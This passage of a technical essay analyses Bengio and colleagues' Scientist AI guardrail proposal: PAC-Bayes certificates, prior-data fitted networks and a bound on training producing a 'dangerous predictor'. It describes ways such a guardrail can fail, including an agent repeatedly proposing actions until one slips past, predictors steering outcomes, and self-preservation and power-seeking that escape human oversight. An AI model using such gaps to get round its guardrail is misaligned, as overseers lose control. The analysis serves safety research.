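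With a prior probability of 1/1,024 for each list, the second bound gives no guarantee unless $\alpha$ is below about 0.001, and a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha<0.00005$. When $\alpha$ was close to zero, the guardrail based on this bound rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging over the posterior. The guardrail based on the first bound was also very cautious, even though its theorem didn't apply because the data were not i.i.d.

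Even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was 10% per action, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each lead to an explosion 93% of the time. A per-query guarantee keeps the total risk low only if the limit per query is low enough for the number of queries.

### Replacing the posterior with a network

The proofs compare exact posterior probabilities, so they don't cover a network that approximates them. Suppose the true theory has a posterior probability of 0.1% and the cutoff for the shortlist is 0.01%, but a network gives the theory 0.001% and raises all the others in proportion. The KL divergence between the exact posterior and the network's is only 0.0036 nats, so training would barely penalize the error. But the true theory drops off the shortlist, and the bound can fail.

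A certificate for the inference network would limit its average approximation error. The clearest example is **prior-data fitted networks** (PFNs), which make predictions from tables of data. During training, a simulator draws a theory from the prior, then uses it to generate a dataset and one more example. The network predicts the new example's label from the dataset and the example's features. Given that information, the label is a random draw from the exact Bayesian prediction, so no predictor can do better on average than the exact prediction.

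Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, express this as an identity. Let $R$ be the average negative log-probability that a predictor gives to the correct label, $\pi$ the exact Bayesian prediction and $q$ the network's. Then

$$R(q)-R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)\big].$$

The right side is the network's average approximation error, which they call the amortization error. A certificate on $R(q)$ bounds the sum of this error and $R(\pi)$, the uncertainty that remains even with exact inference.

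The same separation works for yes-or-no questions and squared error, which lies between 0 and 1 and so fits the standard PAC-Bayes theorem. Suppose the certificate is 0.10 and exact inference would have an average squared error of 0.08. The network's average squared distance from the exact probabilities is then at most 0.02, so its typical error is at most about 14 percentage points. If the 0.08 is unknown, we can only conclude that the typical error is at most about 32 points.

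Each simulated task counts as one independent example, so $n$ can be in the millions. But the simulator can also supply a fresh test set. With ten million new tasks, the 95% upper confidence limit on the squared-error risk of the single trained network would be only 0.0004 above the measured value. PAC-Bayes is therefore mainly useful here when simulation takes a lot of compute.

Scientist AI learns from one real dataset, so it has no simulator to supply the right answers. Bengio and colleagues write its training objective as an average loss over queries, which is zero only if every answer matches the exact posterior. If each query's loss were computable and bounded, randomly drawn queries could serve as the examples for a certificate. The 2026 paper specifies which properties the objective must have but doesn't give a formula for it.

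Such a certificate would still bound only the average error. If the average squared error is at most 0.0001, at most 1% of queries have an error above 10 percentage points. But if 1% do, and an agent considers 300 independent actions drawn from the same distribution, there is a 95% chance that at least one has such an error. An agent that keeps proposing actions until the guardrail accepts one would tend to find actions whose harm the network underestimates. Bengio and colleagues also named this as an open problem in 2024.

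### How large the errors are

For most priors, nobody can compute the exact posterior. Hülskamp and colleagues therefore built a test case in which small neural networks with random weights generate the labels, and estimated the exact predictions with long runs of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that converges to the posterior. The PFN's average loss was very close to the loss of these estimates, both for simple Gaussian features and for realistic tables. The remaining gap was largest for dataset sizes that were uncommon in training.

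For the priors that people use in practice, they trained several networks independently and compared their predictions. The disagreement between networks reflects only part of their error. Suppose the exact answer is 50%. If two networks answer 40% and 60%, averaging their answers removes the error. If both answer 70%, they agree, but averaging doesn't reduce the error.

More training data reduced the loss about as fast as theory predicts, but disagreement between networks shrank little after roughly 10,000 training datasets. At that point, two TabICLv2 networks chose different classes for 9.1% of real test examples, and further data lowered this rate only to 7.6%. For nanoTabPFN, the other type of PFN studied, the rate fell from 6.7% to 3.7%. Increasing TabICLv2 from 1.5 million to 9 million weights lowered the rate from 7.5% to 5.9%. Averaging independently trained networks improved the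 log-probability of the correct answers by 1.7% to 3.1%.

Both the gap to the reference and the gains from averaging came from a small share of inputs. Hülskamp and colleagues think these inputs are probably rare under the training prior, so errors on them hardly affect the training loss. A guardrail has the same problem if dangerous situations are rare in its training data.

In *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-asymptotic Guarantees*, Li and Tang (2026) bound the approximation error for two families of statistical models. To reach a given accuracy, the number of simulated datasets needs to grow only polynomially with the size of each dataset. This accuracy is again an average over simulated datasets. For a single dataset, they suggest starting Markov chains from the network's answer, which can correct some of its error but takes extra computation.

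All these averages are over datasets drawn from the training prior. Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) point out in *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* that accuracy deteriorates when a real dataset comes from a different mechanism. The exact posterior may also be wrong for such a dataset.

### The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor

Scattered errors are less worrying than errors that all favour the same harmful outcome. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues try to show that training is very unlikely to produce a network with errors of the second kind.

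They start from a harmful event $H$, such as the system escaping human oversight. The guardrail withholds an answer if the network itself predicts that releasing it would raise the log-odds of $H$, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by at least $\alpha$ (a new threshold, unrelated to the shortlist). They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind this guardrail would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. The probabilities in this definition come from the exact posterior.

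Let $\nu_0$ be the distribution of predictors at random initialization and $\nu_t$ their distribution after $t$ training steps. Bengio and colleagues sort predictors into narrow bands by training loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at initialization. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how many times larger that share can become within a band during training. Then, at every training step,

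$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

This holds because, after training, the dangerous share of each band is at most $C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}$, so the average over bands is too. If the initial share is at most one in a trillion and training multiplies it by at most 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion.

The initialization serves as the prior, and the distribution of trained predictors serves as the posterior. The trained network is itself a draw from $\nu_t$, so the bound needs no derandomization. It also contains no measured error. The general inequality for the posterior mass of a bad set would use the KL divergence in place of $C_{\text{bad}}$. If that divergence is 5,000 nats and the bad set's initial share is $10^{-20{,}000}$, the inequality still allows a probability of 11%. The new bound can be much lower because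 it assumes that training does not single out the dangerous predictors.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the initial share is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail protects users of a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm occurs only if the guardrail misjudges 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of the predictors in a band made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. They present this as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

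However, a network's mistakes often have a common cause. If one predictor in a million has learned to treat flattering replies as always harmless, that rule alone could produce all 10,000 mistakes, and the share would be at least $10^{-6}$.

Early in training, a network might be dangerous as a chatbot guardrail without having learned any wrong rule. The guardrail compares the predicted harm with and without the release, so a network that ignores the proposed reply predicts no difference and lets everything through. An untrained network probably comes close to this. Dangerous predictors could then be common in the high-loss bands, which would make $R_{\text{shell}}$ large, since it is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. The paper's appendix seems to assume a different guardrail, which accepts a reply only if the predicted probability of harm is below a fixed threshold. With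 that guardrail, an untrained network that answers 50% to everything would block every reply. The appendix also gives a version of the bound that weights each band by how often trained predictors fall in it, so high-loss bands hardly count late in training.

### Whether training enriches the dangerous share

Formally, $C_{\text{bad}}$ only has to be finite. This is nearly automatic with finitely many bands, since $C_{\text{bad}}$ can be one divided by the smallest positive share. But that value makes the product at least 1, and the bound is useful only if $C_{\text{bad}}$ is far below $1/R_{\text{shell}}$.

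The main argument for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. This condition rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes, and even choosing between saved versions of the network by how they performed after deployment. Bengio and colleagues formalize the condition as a symmetry. If possible futures can be rearranged without changing the past or any prior probabilities, training must treat a predictor and its rearranged counterpart alike.

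They illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, in a direction that published forecasts influence. A predictor with this symmetry can't steer the number towards 5, because its mirror image would steer towards −5. But it can steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image.

Some of the worst harms may be like the 0 in this example. Bengio and colleagues cite the argument that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to preserve itself and gain power. If so, the symmetry would not protect against losing control, because the danger would remain after swapping one final goal for another. They would reply that such a predictor must misjudge many safety queries, which raises its training loss. But if the relevant queries make up a millionth of the training distribution, getting all of them wrong raises the average loss by only a millionth of the loss on each.

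Training can also favour some networks over others with the same loss for reasons unrelated to consequences. Suppose one in a million networks in some band lies in a flat region of weight space, training almost always ends in such regions, and all the dangerous networks happen to lie there. The dangerous share then rises a millionfold, for example from one in a billion to one in a thousand. Bengio and colleagues call this possibility accidental correlation.

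Their appendix compares the two effects. In its simplest model, the errors of the predictors in a band point in random directions. Let $m$ be the number of queries that a dangerous predictor must misjudge, and $\rho$ the factor by which its mean squared error on them must exceed its average over all queries. If these queries are a small part of the total, the formula limits the dangerous share to about

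$$\exp\left[-\frac m2\,(\rho\ln\rho-\rho+1)\right].$$

For $\rho=100$ the exponent is about 181 nats per critical query, but for $\rho=2$ it is only 0.19. They expect the logarithm of the enrichment to be at most proportional to $m$, but they don't estimate the constant. If training made each critical mistake $e$ times as likely, the log enrichment would be one nat per query, enough to cancel the rarity at $\rho=2$ but not at $\rho=100$. $\rho$ grows as training reduces the average error, because the errors needed for harm stay the same size. The argument is therefore weakest early in training, although the theorem is meant to cover every step.

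The 2026 paper contains no experiments, but it proposes testing whether quantities that influence training, such as gradients or curvature, predict some harmless stand-in for danger among networks in the same loss band. If they do, the enrichment could be large. Existing results give some reason for caution, because a few runs were enough to reveal differences in behaviour in D'Amour and colleagues' stress tests, even though those networks learned from fixed data with no reward for consequences.

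Measuring the initial share is harder. A randomly initialized network almost never has a low loss, so drawing more of these networks would not reach the bands where training ends. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching those bands for dangerous predictors, which could refute a claim that they are rare but couldn't prove it. One could instead train 300 predictors independently and test each one. If none were dangerous, one could conclude with 95% confidence that training produces a dangerous predictor with probability at most 1%, without assuming anything about enrichment. This would be very expensive for large models, and it requires a reliable test for danger.

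Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result for readers who reject the enrichment requirement. If the network converges to the exact posterior, and the exact posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the deployed system becomes safe in the limit of enough training. The limit on each answer doesn't guarantee that the exact posterior is safe behind the guardrail. If 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the increases add up to 10, the probability of harm rises from one in a million to about 2%. In both results, danger excludes harms that the exact posterior doesn't predict because the data contain too little evidence of them.
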